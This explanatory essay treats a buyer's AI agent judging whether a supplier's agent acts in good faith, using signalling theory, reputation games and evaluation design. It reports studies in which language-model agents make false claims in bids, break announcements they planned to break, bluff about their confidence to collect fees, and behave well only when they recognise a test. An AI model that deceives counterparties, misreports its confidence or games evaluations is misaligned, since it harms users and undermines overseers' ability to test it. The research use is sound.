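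A bad-faith supplier might also pay the deposit and deliver properly instead of walking away. Good deliveries are then weaker evidence of good faith, as with inspections. This might not matter for the current contract, but it would if the buyer took those deliveries as a reason to drop the deposit from the next one.

### When words and effort cost almost nothing

Some signals used to work only because writing took time. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies proposals on an online labour platform. Before language models, tailoring a proposal to the job worked as a signal, like education in Spence's model. Employers would pay more for workers who sent tailored proposals, and tailoring predicted whether a worker would complete the job. After language models came into wide use, the amount employers would pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion.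 Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took more effort scored lower for tailoring.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the introduction of a cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com, an online labour platform. Access to the tool made letters more tailored, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. It fell more among experienced employers, and employers began to rely more on work histories. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued excellent human-written letters more.

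These studies concern ability and diligence, but the same reasoning applies to signs of good faith that rely on effort. A long apology, a detailed explanation or a dozen counter-offers once suggested that someone at the supplier cared enough to spend time on the problem. A language model can write all of them in seconds, for either type of supplier. In the George Washington University Hospital case, the labour board at first treated the number of proposals as evidence in the hospital's favour. Two software agents could exchange as many in a few minutes, so a buyer should give the count almost no weight.

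Language models also produce false claims readily. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, and each agent had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines. When each agent made a single bid and the instructions didn't mention deception, between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one false claim, depending on the model, and the average was between three and four per session. Another language model counted the false claims, and it is difficult to decide which statements are deceptive. If the counts are roughly right, though, a confident sales pitch from such an agent is weak evidence that it can do the job.

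Making messages easier to write doesn't always make them less informative. In a podcast interview about *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Bo Cowgill argued that AI makes senders harder to tell apart under some conditions and reveals differences in skill more clearly under others. For instance, an honest supplier could have a model turn its production logs into a detailed account of a delay, with machine numbers and times that the buyer can check. A supplier acting in bad faith can have a model invent an equally detailed account, but each checkable detail increases the risk of getting caught.

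A signal stays informative if a language model can't make it easier to send, or at least can't make it easier for a bad-faith supplier. Refunds, free replacement parts and reserved machine time still cost the supplier something, although a bad-faith supplier will also pay for them if it expects to gain more later. An apology with a refund is therefore better evidence of good faith than a more eloquent apology without one. A supplier's past record can also make its statements credible, and employers seem to have reached the same conclusion about work histories.

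Documents are still informative if the buyer can confirm them with the issuer. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik distinguishes cheap talk from *verifiable disclosure*, where a party can withhold information but can't lie. Sobel explains why withholding may not help. Suppose the buyer asks how much steel each supplier has. The supplier with the most will produce a warehouse receipt, because otherwise the buyer would assume it has only an average amount. The supplier with the next most then has the same reason to produce one, and so on, until only suppliers with no steel stay silent. This reasoning fails if some suppliers can't obtain a receipt or have a legitimate reason for secrecy. A receipt also proves only that a supplier has the steel, not that it intends to ship it to the buyer.

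The buyer can make some statements it cannot check more informative by attaching a cost to lying. *Private Languages* (2026) cites a result by Kartik that such costs can lead senders to reveal more than they would through cheap talk. For example, the buyer could write the supplier's account of its stock into the contract, so the supplier would owe damages if the account proved false. Like the deposit, this clause helps only if someone might eventually discover the lie.

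### When announcements and actions differ

If a supplier loses nothing by making a promise, the promise is not evidence of the supplier's intent at the time. It can become evidence later, when the buyer compares it with what the supplier did. For example, without a promised date, a delivery on the 10th may not count as late.

The buyer learns more from the comparison if an honest supplier can easily avoid breaking its word. In the earlier example, a late delivery had a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Suppose the buyer now lets suppliers change the date without penalty up to two days beforehand. Good-faith suppliers will report most of their delays, and might miss the final date only 10% of the time. If bad-faith suppliers keep quiet to stop the buyer from finding another source, and miss the final date 50% of the time, the ratio is 0.2. One missed date then lowers a belief of 0.80 to 0.44,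 compared with 0.67 before. A bad-faith supplier could also give notice, but the buyer would then have time to look for another source.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language-model agents break their announcements and whether they plan to. Five agents played a game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan stating what it intended to do, what it would announce and how it would react to the others. The agents then made public announcements in turn, which cost nothing and weren't binding, and finally chose their actions in private. After each round, they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

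An agent breaks its announcement if it acts differently from what it announced. Shi and colleagues call this premeditated if the agent's private plan already contained the different action, and impulsive if the agent planned and announced one action but then chose another. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games, with 20 runs of each combination. The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke when all five agents ran on the same model, with the percentage of all announcements broken with premeditation in brackets.

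| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners: order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill | 97 (97) | 27 (26) | 98 (98) |
| Bar: go out or stay home, with fun only if under half go | 49 (16) | 37 (27) | 99 (99) |
| Fishing: take fish from a lake that collapses if overfished | 74 (40) | 54 (48) | 10 (3) |
| Volunteer: one agent must forgo a small gain or all lose | 29 (1) | 62 (28) | 66 (57) |
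| Public goods: contribute to a shared pool | 26 (24) | 20 (18) | 88 (83) |
| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15 (12) | 0 (0) | 25 (19) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude never broke an announcement in the weakest-link game but broke most of them in the volunteer game. Llama was the most reliable of the three in the fishing game and the least reliable in most others. A buyer that knew which model the supplier's agent ran on would still need to know what the agent stood to gain from the deal. The buyer also could not assume that a broken promise was a planned lie. Nearly all of GPT's broken announcements were premeditated in the diners game, but fewer than 5% were premeditated in the volunteer game.

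Some broken announcements didn't hurt anyone. In the diners game, each agent earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. An agent that alone orders the expensive dish earns 6.80 and leaves the others with 1.80 each. GPT agents always ordered the expensive dish, so they earned 2 each. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 on average. Similarly, a supplier might promise delivery on the 10th and deliver on the 5th. The buyer's agent should therefore check who gained from a mismatch before treating it as evidence of bad faith.

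Accurate announcements didn't always mean cooperation. When GPT and Claude agents played the diners game together, about 90% of both models' announcements in the first round were false. The agents typically announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish, and their trust ratings of each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0, although their orders hadn't changed and they still earned 2 each. The ratings reflected how well announcements predicted actions, which is only part of trust.

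A single Llama agent did badly among agents of another model, apparently because it treated their announcements as commitments. It earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62. It earned even less when it announced last, after hearing the others. But two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 2.85 more than the GPT agents did, so the disadvantage depended on the mix of agents. The gaps were also much smaller in several other games.

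Shi and colleagues could separate planned lies from changes of mind only because they had every agent write down a plan that they could read. A buyer has no such access to the supplier's agent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that even the written plans are imperfect evidence, because a model's account of its intentions may not match the computation that produces its actions. The prompts may also have made the agents more consistent. Each agent had to state its intended action and its planned announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ, and it saw its plan again just before it acted.

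A buyer who can't see a supplier's private plan can sometimes use records from before the promise instead. If the supplier's agent promised on a Monday to deliver a batch on the 1st, but a carrier's records show that the agent had booked the same batch to another customer the previous Friday, a change of mind is unlikely to explain the broken promise. The agent might still have overlooked the booking. If the booking is dated after the promise, the supplier may have meant to keep its word until it got a better offer.

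## What a good record shows in repeated dealings

A bad-faith supplier may properly fill a trial order, or a whole series of orders, to win a bigger one that it can cheat on. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a party that must decide whether to trust another whose motives it doesn't know, and can judge the other's reliability only by its actions. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or useful service. An enemy can do the same, and pass for a friend until it gains more by exploiting its reputation than by keeping it.

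The value of a clean record as evidence therefore depends on whether a cheat would have cheated by now. We can calculate this using a small game.

### A game with two rounds

In each round, the buyer's agent either trusts the supplier with an order or abstains. Abstaining gives both sides 0. If the supplier honours the order, each side earns 1. If it betrays the buyer, it earns 3, the buyer loses 3, and the buyer never orders from it again. A good-faith supplier always honours its orders, while a bad-faith one does whatever earns it the most in total. Both sides know the payoffs and the number of rounds. The trust threshold for these payoffs is 0.75, so the buyer places an order only if the supplier is at least 75% likely to honour it.

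In the last round, a bad-faith supplier betrays the buyer, because it gains 3 by doing so instead of 1 and has no future orders to protect. The buyer therefore places a last order only if it believes the probability that the supplier is acting in good faith is at least 0.75.

Suppose there are two rounds and the buyer's belief that the supplier is acting in good faith is 0.8. A bad-faith supplier that honours the first order will get the second, so it earns 1 on the first and 3 by cheating on the second, compared with 3 if it cheats at once. It therefore always honours the first order, as a good-faith supplier would, so the honoured order has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the buyer's belief stays at 0.8. The buyer then places the second order and has a one-in-five chance of losing 3.

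At a starting belief of 0.6, the bad-faith supplier can't follow a fixed plan. If it always honoured the first order, the buyer would learn nothing, stay at 0.6 and refuse the second, so the supplier would have done better to cheat on the first. If it always cheated on the first order, an honoured one would prove good faith and win the second for certain, so the supplier would have done better to wait. The only stable solution is for it to honour the first order with some probability h. After an honoured order, the buyer's belief is

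0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4h),

which equals 0.75 when h is one half. At exactly 0.75 the buyer does equally well by trusting and by abstaining, so it can trust with any probability q. The supplier is willing to randomise only if waiting pays as much as cheating now, which means that 1 + 3q = 3, so q is two thirds.

The buyer places the first order because the chance that the supplier honours it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If there were only one round, the buyer would turn the same supplier away. Under this arrangement, an honest supplier loses the second order one time in three despite a perfect record.

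### Why more rounds make trust easier

The same reasoning gives the belief the buyer needs at the start of a longer relationship. By Bayes' rule, the belief after an honoured order is the belief before it divided by the total probability that the supplier honours it. If the buyer's belief is p with two rounds left, and an honoured order has to raise that belief to 0.75, the total probability is p/0.75. The buyer needs this probability to be at least 0.75, so p must be at least 0.75², or about 0.56. With three rounds left, an honoured order only has to raise the belief to 0.56, so p can be as low as 0.75³, or about 0.42. In general, with k rounds left, p must be at least 0.75 to the power k.

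For ten rounds this is about 0.06, so a buyer can sensibly place the first of ten orders with a supplier it considers 94% likely to be a cheat.

The table shows a ten-round relationship that starts with a belief of 0.20. Each row applies if the supplier has honoured every order up to that point.

| Round | Belief in good faith before the order | Chance that the buyer trusts | Chance that a bad-faith supplier honours the order |
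|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 |

The buyer learns nothing from the first four honoured orders, because a cheat would honour them too. If the buyer's agent assumed that a cheat would strike half the time, it would double its odds that the seller is honest after each of these orders and reach a probability of 0.80, when the correct figure is still 0.20. Any agent that raises a trust score after every good delivery can make the same mistake. The correct probability starts to rise only once a cheat might already have struck, and after nine honoured orders there is still a one-in-four chance that the tenth will be a betrayal.

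A buyer can still profit from repeated dealings when the seller's record is uninformative. The buyer expects to gain about 4.4 over the whole relationship, nearly all of it in the first four rounds, when even a cheat behaves well.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) works out this kind of equilibrium for a firm that wants a reputation for aggression. A monopolist faces possible rivals one after another. Each rival can enter the market or stay out, and the monopolist can respond to entry by starting a price war or giving way. A rival that enters gains b, a number between 0 and 1, if the monopolist gives way, and loses 1 − b if the monopolist fights. A price war costs the monopolist 1, while giving way costs it nothing.

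If everyone knows these payoffs, threats of a price war are useless. The monopolist won't fight the last rival, because there are no later ones to deter. Fighting the second-to-last rival therefore wouldn't deter the last, so the monopolist won't fight that one either. This reasoning extends back to the first rival, so every rival enters. The economist Selten had called this the chain-store paradox, because common sense suggests that a firm would fight early rivals to scare off later ones. By the same argument, a supplier that the buyer knew to be in bad faith would get none of the ten orders.

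Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting, which gives an ordinary monopolist a reason to imitate one that does. With n rivals left, the next one stays out if it thinks the chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting is above b^n, which has the same form as the buyer's 0.75^k. If b is one half and the rivals initially put that chance at 10%, they all stay out until only three remain. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise found that it can be rational to fight a price war against early rivals, even if the war itself loses money, because it deters others.

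A monopolist that its rivals fear rarely has to fight, so they may never learn whether it would have. The buyer at least receives goods while it waits to learn about its supplier.

These solutions require the buyer's agent to know what a cheat would earn from each order, and both sides to randomise with exactly the right probabilities. Real agents are unlikely to do this, but the argument about the early rounds requires only that a bad-faith supplier can see that later orders are worth more to it than cheating now.

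### Impatience, rising stakes and an uncertain end

An impatient cheat may not wait to build up a good record. Suppose that the supplier values earnings in the next round at only a fraction δ of the same earnings now, perhaps because it is short of cash or has told its agent to maximise this quarter's revenue. Cheating now is worth 3 and waiting one round to cheat is worth at most 1 + 3δ, so waiting is better only if δ is above two thirds. A less patient cheat cheats at the first opportunity, so a single honoured order proves good faith. The buyer can't use this to test a supplier it distrusts, though, because when the possible cheat is this impatient, the buyer must be at least 75% confident of the supplier's good faith before it can risk the first order.

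When the supplier's patience, δ, is above two thirds, the beliefs in the table stay the same. Patience affects only the probability that the buyer trusts the supplier in rounds where the buyer randomises. That probability becomes 2/(3δ), which keeps the supplier indifferent between cheating and waiting.

The size of the orders matters similarly. If each order is r times as large as the one before, a fully patient cheat gains by waiting whenever 1 + 3r is more than 3, which again means r is above two thirds. Orders that stay the same size or grow therefore always give it a reason to behave well for now. It would be tempted to cheat early only if each order were more than a third smaller than the last.

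A buyer that starts with small trial orders and gradually increases them limits its early losses, but it has to be more reluctant to trust the supplier later. If the orders double each time, the buyer should trust the supplier only one time in three in the rounds where it randomises, even though the supplier's record is perfect.

An uncertain end changes the meaning of a record more deeply. Suppose the relationship continues after each round with probability c. A supplier that honours every order expects to earn 1/(1 − c) in total, which is more than 3 if c is above two thirds and is 8 if c = 7/8. With no known last round in which to cheat, even a wholly selfish supplier can do best by staying honest indefinitely, as long as the buyer would stop dealing with it after a betrayal.

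A long clean record then shows that honesty has been profitable for the supplier, but gives little evidence of what the supplier would do if that changed. This may not matter to the buyer for routine orders. It should matter when the relationship is about to end, for example when the buyer announces a change of supplier or the supplier prepares to leave the market.

### When single betrayals are hard to see

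In the game, the buyer notices every betrayal, but many real betrayals are less obvious. For instance, a supplier may skimp on quality control when most batches would pass inspection either way. A false reputation doesn't necessarily last forever in such cases, even though every bad batch could have an innocent explanation.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) models a long-lived party that deals with a succession of customers, who see only noisy results of what it does. The party is either committed, and always acts in the same way, or strategic, and acts in its own interest. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, if the party is strategic, the customers' belief that it is committed will eventually fall to zero with probability 1.

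The proof supposes that the belief levels off somewhere above zero and derives a contradiction. If it has levelled off, the results no longer help customers tell the two types apart, so customers must expect both types to behave alike. They therefore treat the supplier as though it were committed. A strategic supplier can then gain by cutting corners, because one more bad batch will hardly move a settled belief. But if it keeps cutting corners, customers can tell from the frequency of bad batches that it isn't behaving like the committed type.

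If customers could see every action, a false reputation could last, because a single lapse would expose the supplier and bring immediate punishment. That threat can keep a strategic supplier behaving honestly forever.

The theorem sets no limit on how long "eventually" can be, and it can be a long time. Suppose that 10% of an honest supplier's batches fail inspection, compared with 15% for one that always skimps. A failed batch multiplies the odds of good faith by 0.10/0.15 = 0.67, and a good one by 0.90/0.85 = 1.06. If the supplier always skimps, the odds of good faith typically halve about once every 57 batches, which is nearly five years for a buyer that receives one batch a month.

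A strategic supplier can do very well in the meantime. Cripps and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier one by Fudenberg and Levine, in which a sufficiently patient party earns, on average over the whole relationship, almost as much as if it could bind itself to the committed type's behaviour. The two results are compatible because, for any given degree of patience, the belief that the supplier is the committed type may at first be high enough to protect its profits but will eventually fall too low to do so.

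The theorem also depends on several conditions, and a buyer should check them before it counts on time to expose a cheat:

- Every result must be possible after every action, so that no single observation proves anything.
- With enough observations, the frequencies of the results must reveal what the supplier is doing. Slightly inferior steel that no inspection can detect breaks this condition, and a reputation built on it may last.
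- The committed type's behaviour must draw one best response from customers, and it must be something a strategic supplier would not choose in a single deal with customers who respond that way. If a deposit makes cheating unprofitable, a strategic supplier can keep its reputation for honesty because it has no reason to depart from it.
- The supplier's type must stay the same.

The last condition is doubtful for software agents, since a supplier can change its agent's type by rewriting a prompt. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a realistic model of lasting reputations needs a source of new uncertainty about types, and they cite models in which the type changes at random. If the type can change, a buyer can never finish learning about its supplier, and old deliveries are weaker evidence than recent ones.

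Their main proof covers customers who each deal only once. With further technical assumptions, they extend it to a single customer who deals repeatedly, as the buyer does.

### Accidents and forgiveness

Noise also creates the opposite problem, because a buyer that walks away after the first bad batch will lose honest suppliers. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how people deal with this by having 384 volunteers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can pay to give the other a larger benefit. In the main experiments, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's actual move, but not the intended one. After every round the match continued with probability 7/8, so nobody knew when it would end.

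When the benefit was at least twice the cost, most players did not retaliate against a partner's first defection. They cooperated 63% to 67% of the time right after it. When there were no errors and the benefit was four times the cost, the figure was 42%. Many players said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt.

Leniency helped when cooperation was valuable enough. The table shows the average points per match that some of the strategies would earn against the mix of strategies people used.

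| Strategy | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |
| Cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Copy the partner's last move | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Defect only after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 29.67 |

The ranking reverses completely between the two columns. A buyer can't choose the right amount of patience without knowing what the relationship is worth and how the other side tends to behave. FORRT's entry for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in an atlas of replications lists one replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

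Bayes' rule helps to explain why leniency makes sense. Suppose a partner either always means to cooperate or always means to defect, and the error rate is 1/8. A partner who means to cooperate appears to defect 1/8 of the time, and one who means to defect does so 7/8 of the time. Each defection therefore divides the odds of good intentions by 7, and each cooperative move multiplies them by 7. If the odds start even, three cooperative rounds and one defection leave them at 49 to 1 in favour of good intentions, because the defection cancels only one of the cooperative rounds.

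A careful cheat is much harder to catch. A partner who defects on purpose only one time in four will appear to defect 31% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an honest one. Each apparent defection then lowers the odds that the partner is honest to only 0.4 times their previous value, and each apparent cooperative move raises them by a factor of about 1.3. Some players reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping that their partner would mistake the defections for errors. But Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that at most 2% of players used the simple version of this strategy, cooperating once and then always defecting.

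Predictable forgiveness is also easy to exploit. A player who defects every other round never triggers a rule that punishes only two defections in a row, unless an error occurs. In the treatments with larger benefits, the best strategies Fudenberg and colleagues considered defected first and then played leniently, although nobody seems to have used them there and their advantage was often tiny. Similarly, a buyer's agent that always excuses the first late delivery of the quarter could expect a bad-faith supplier to be late once a quarter.

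*It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) reports a later experiment in which players could see what their partner had meant to do as well as what happened. The table gives the share of cooperative choices.

| Benefit relative to cost | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 times | 59% | 75% | 78% |

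When players could see each other's intentions, cooperation returned to roughly the level without errors. Players still lost points to errors, but the errors did much less damage to trust. When a partner's intention and actual move differed, players responded to the intention 82% of the time. They also used simpler strategies based only on the previous round, which suggests that they had been using longer histories mainly to work out what their partner meant. A buyer that can't see its supplier's intentions still has to infer them from a longer history.

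Some players took the outcome into account. When the benefit was small, about 15% of players punished defections they knew to be accidental. When it was large, about 19% forgave a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by mistake.

### Reputation and reported confidence

A supplier's agent also builds a record when it states how sure it is that it can do a job. An overconfident forecast is harder to punish than a broken promise, because an honest forecaster who is 90% sure will still fail one time in ten. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) modelled this problem in *The Confidence Game*. In their model, a user can do each task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an AI agent a fee worth less than her effort to try it.

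Each task is either easy or hard for the agent, and the agent knows its chance of success. It reports high or low confidence, and the user then decides whether to delegate. An honest agent reports its confidence truthfully, while a strategic one wants to collect the most fees and gets paid even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees the result only if she delegates.

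Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting by strategic agents can't be an equilibrium in the two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck for a failure that followed a confident report. An agent facing a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it failed.

How much a strategic agent bluffs depends on how secure its reputation is. Suppose the user delegates only after confident reports. Let κ be the weight the agent puts on the current fee divided by the weight it puts on the next one.

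| Agent's reputation | When it bluffs on every hard task |
|---|---|
| Robust: survives a failure | Always |
| Fragile: survives a success but not a failure | If κ is greater than the chance of failing a hard task |
| Exposed: lost after any confident report that leads to delegation | If κ is greater than 1 |

In the fragile case, a bluff earns one fee for certain and risks the next. If the agent fails 80% of hard tasks, it will bluff on all of them when the current fee is worth more to it than 80% of the next one. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. As in the game with ten orders, how patient it is affects how often the user has to forgive a failure, but not how often it bluffs.

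An agent with a better reputation bluffs more. The more the user believes in the agent's honesty and ability, the more readily she blames a failure on bad luck, and the more bluffs the agent can get away with. A long good record can therefore make a supplier's next confident forecast less reliable than its earlier ones.

An agent may also understate its confidence. If it expects to fail, it has some reason to want the user to turn it down, because she won't see it fail if she doesn't delegate. But understating confidence on easy tasks can benefit the agent only if the user takes a low report to be at least as good a sign as a high one, which requires her to believe that fewer than half of agents are honest.

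Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that any false report had to come from the incentives. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and agent patience, it reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks. It almost never understated its confidence, reporting 98% of easy tasks correctly. Where a strategic agent should in theory always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. Its payoff estimates suggest that it was too pessimistic, because it put the chance that the user would delegate after a confident report at only 68%, when she was certain to. It also underestimated how secure its reputation was, so a model with a more accurate picture of the user might bluff more.

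The effect persisted when the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Outside the game, its confidence averaged 82% and it got 73% right. The game's incentives widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 percentage points to 19. More importantly for a user, its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% in it.

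Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who took the model's reports in the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model bluffed would still suffer 71% of that loss, because the model often gave the same report for hard and easy tasks, and she could not then tell them apart. When every agent was strategic, a trusting user did better without an agent unless at least 64% of the agents were highly able.

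A buyer could use the comparison that exposed the model to test a supplier's agent. The buyer would ask the agent how confident it is about some jobs when no order depends on the answer, and about similar jobs when an order does. A gap between the two sets of answers would show how far the incentive distorts the forecasts, as long as the agent believes the first set won't affect future orders.

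## Testing a counterparty that may recognise the test

Asking the supplier's agent for forecasts when no order depends on them is a small test. A test is a situation the receiver creates because good-faith and bad-faith counterparties should act differently in it. A receiver that only watches sees only the situations that happen to arise, and a careful cheat behaves well in most of them. The buyer's agent can instead offer what looks like an unmonitored chance to cheat. For example, it could pay an invoice twice and see whether the supplier's agent mentions it, or have crates sent to a warehouse where nobody seems to check the contents, then count the contents.

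Suppose a bad-faith supplier underfills one crate in ten when it thinks nobody will count, and an honest supplier never does. If the two are equally punctual, the buyer can't tell them apart by their delivery dates, but a single short crate shows bad faith. A full crate is only weak evidence of honesty, because a bad-faith supplier that thinks nobody will count also sends one nine times out of ten. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the buyer has to repeat the test many times.

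### How many tests it takes

Let m be the chance that a bad-faith supplier cheats in a test that it takes for an ordinary order, r the chance that it recognises a test, and n the number of tests. If it never cheats when it recognises a test, it cheats in any one of them with probability (1 − r)m. If the tests are independent, the buyer catches it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − (1 − r)m)^n.

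The table uses m = 0.1.

| Chance of recognising a test | Chance of catching the cheat in 50 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 59 |
| 0.9 | 39% | 299 |
| 1 | 0% | No number is enough |

The formula assumes that whether the supplier recognises one test is independent of whether it recognises the others, but recognition usually has a cause. Perhaps the test orders all come from a new account, or are in round numbers. A supplier that has noticed this will recognise the fiftieth test as easily as the first, so a buyer with hundreds of small orders can't count on making up for a recognition rate of 0.9 by testing more.

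Suppose nine in ten bad-faith suppliers know the cue and recognise every test, while the rest recognise none. The average recognition rate is still 0.9, but after 50 tests the buyer has caught only the 10% who don't know the cue, and more tests of the same kind won't catch the others.

This can change what the buyer should do. For example, suppose a late delivery has lowered a buyer's belief in the supplier's good faith to 0.67, below the buyer's trust threshold of 0.75. The supplier then passes 50 tests.

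| How bad-faith suppliers recognise tests | Belief in good faith after 50 passes |
|---|---|
| Never | Above 0.99 |
| Each test with probability 0.9, independently | 0.77 |
| Nine suppliers in ten recognise every test, the others none | 0.69 |
| Always | 0.67 |

The two middle rows have the same clean record and average recognition rate. The buyer should place the order in only one of these cases, but it will seldom know which case it is in.

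Using different kinds of test helps more than repeating one kind. If nine in ten cheats know any given cue, and the buyer splits its 50 tests among five kinds whose cues are unrelated, it catches 29% of cheats, compared with 10% when all 50 tests are of one kind.

### Bait that nobody takes

A bad-faith supplier can also pass the tests without recognising them. Like the supplier that filled its trial orders properly, it may be waiting for a large prepaid order, in which case m is zero and the buyer's fifty tests are wasted.

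A supplier may also behave well because it vaguely suspects a test. Suppose underfilling a crate earns it 1 if nobody counts and costs it 9 in lost business if somebody does. It will cheat only when it thinks the chance of a count is below 10%. Once it knows that the buyer sometimes runs tests, it may fill every crate. Full crates are then weak evidence of good intent, as punctual deliveries are under inspection.

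The buyer could offer a bigger temptation, such as a large prepayment with no apparent checks. But the buyer would lose more if the supplier cheated, and the offer would look more like a test.

### What a finite set of tests cannot separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* whether tests can ever establish what an agent would do outside them. The paper is about whether an AI system holds to the goals its developers intend (alignment), but the argument applies equally to a supplier's agent.

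A hypothesis θ describes how the agent would act in every possible situation. It gives the probability π_θ(a | h, z) that the agent takes action a, given the history h of the exchange and a signal z. The signal is anything that tends to differ between tests and ordinary use. The agent's behaviour can depend on z even if the agent doesn't understand z as the sign of a test.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

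1. The evaluator sees the agent's behaviour in only a finite set of histories.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include agents whose behaviour depends on z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree in every tested history, for every signal that can occur in a test, but disagree somewhere else.

The proof then takes only a few lines. Under θ, the probability of a whole test exchange with evaluator's moves o₁, o₂, … and agent's actions a₁, a₂, … is

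Σ_z P(z | test) × Π P(o_i | history so far) × π_θ(a_i | history so far, o_i, z),

where the product Π runs over all the steps. The evaluator's moves follow the test protocol, so their probabilities are the same under θ and θ′. The agent's actions have the same probabilities too, because the two hypotheses agree throughout the tests. Every possible record is therefore equally probable under both, its likelihood ratio is 1, and no way of reading the records can tell θ from θ′ better than chance.

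Santos-Grueiro calls the set of all hypotheses that match the true one in this way the *indistinguishability set*. Passing a series of tests shows that one of these hypotheses is true of the agent, but not which one. For the supplier, the set might include "fills every crate", "fills every crate unless the order is prepaid and larger than any the buyer has tested" and "fills every crate from accounts less than a month old". More tests of the same kind would not rule out any of the three, but a prepaid test order larger than any before it could rule out the second.

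Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in ordinary use. A robust agent takes the safe path with or without guardrails, while a conditional agent takes it only when it sees plenty of them and otherwise tries a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. In ordinary use, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48%.

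The paper also describes a small language model that Santos-Grueiro trained to respond differently depending on whether its instructions signalled a test. This shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that they are common.

The paper emphasises that the result is conditional. It depends mainly on the assumption that a pair like θ and θ′ exists. The theorem would no longer apply if the buyer had some other reason to rule out the conditional supplier, such as knowledge of how the supplier's agent works. The proof doesn't use the assumption that conduct may depend on a signal, but that assumption makes the pair believable, because an agent that responds to a signal can behave differently in exactly the cases that nobody tests.

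Nor does the theorem make the conditional supplier likely. A buyer that thought it far-fetched before the tests can still think so afterwards.

An agent may also depend on a signal without being strategic. A third agent in the lava example relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails when they are missing. A supplier's agent that fills tidy test orders perfectly but botches real ones may be cheating, or it may handle untidy order forms badly. The buyer could check by sending untidy test orders.

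### Why tests are still worth running

The theorem concerns agents that pass the tests. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find violations and show how robust an agent's conduct is within the range they cover. A supplier that keeps a double payment after two reminders has given evidence about its intent, however it might have acted in other situations.

However, recognition makes some failures weaker evidence of bad faith. Suppose every supplier, honest or not, accidentally underfills one crate in a hundred. If a cheat recognises no tests, an underfilled crate divides the odds of good faith by about 11. If it recognises nine in ten tests, it cheats so rarely in tests that an underfilled crate only halves those odds.

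Making tests resemble ordinary dealings also reduces how differently an agent can behave in the two, because the agent can adjust its behaviour only to the extent that it can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro shows that if tests and ordinary dealings are equally common, and the available cues carry I bits of information about whether a situation is a test, the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2I).

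A cue that lets the supplier guess correctly 58% of the time whether an order is a test carries about 0.019 bits, which limits the difference between the cheating rates in tests and on ordinary orders to 0.19. A supplier that never cheats in such tests could therefore cheat on at most 19% of ordinary orders. A cue that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, which puts the limit above 1, so the limit no longer rules out any cheating rate.

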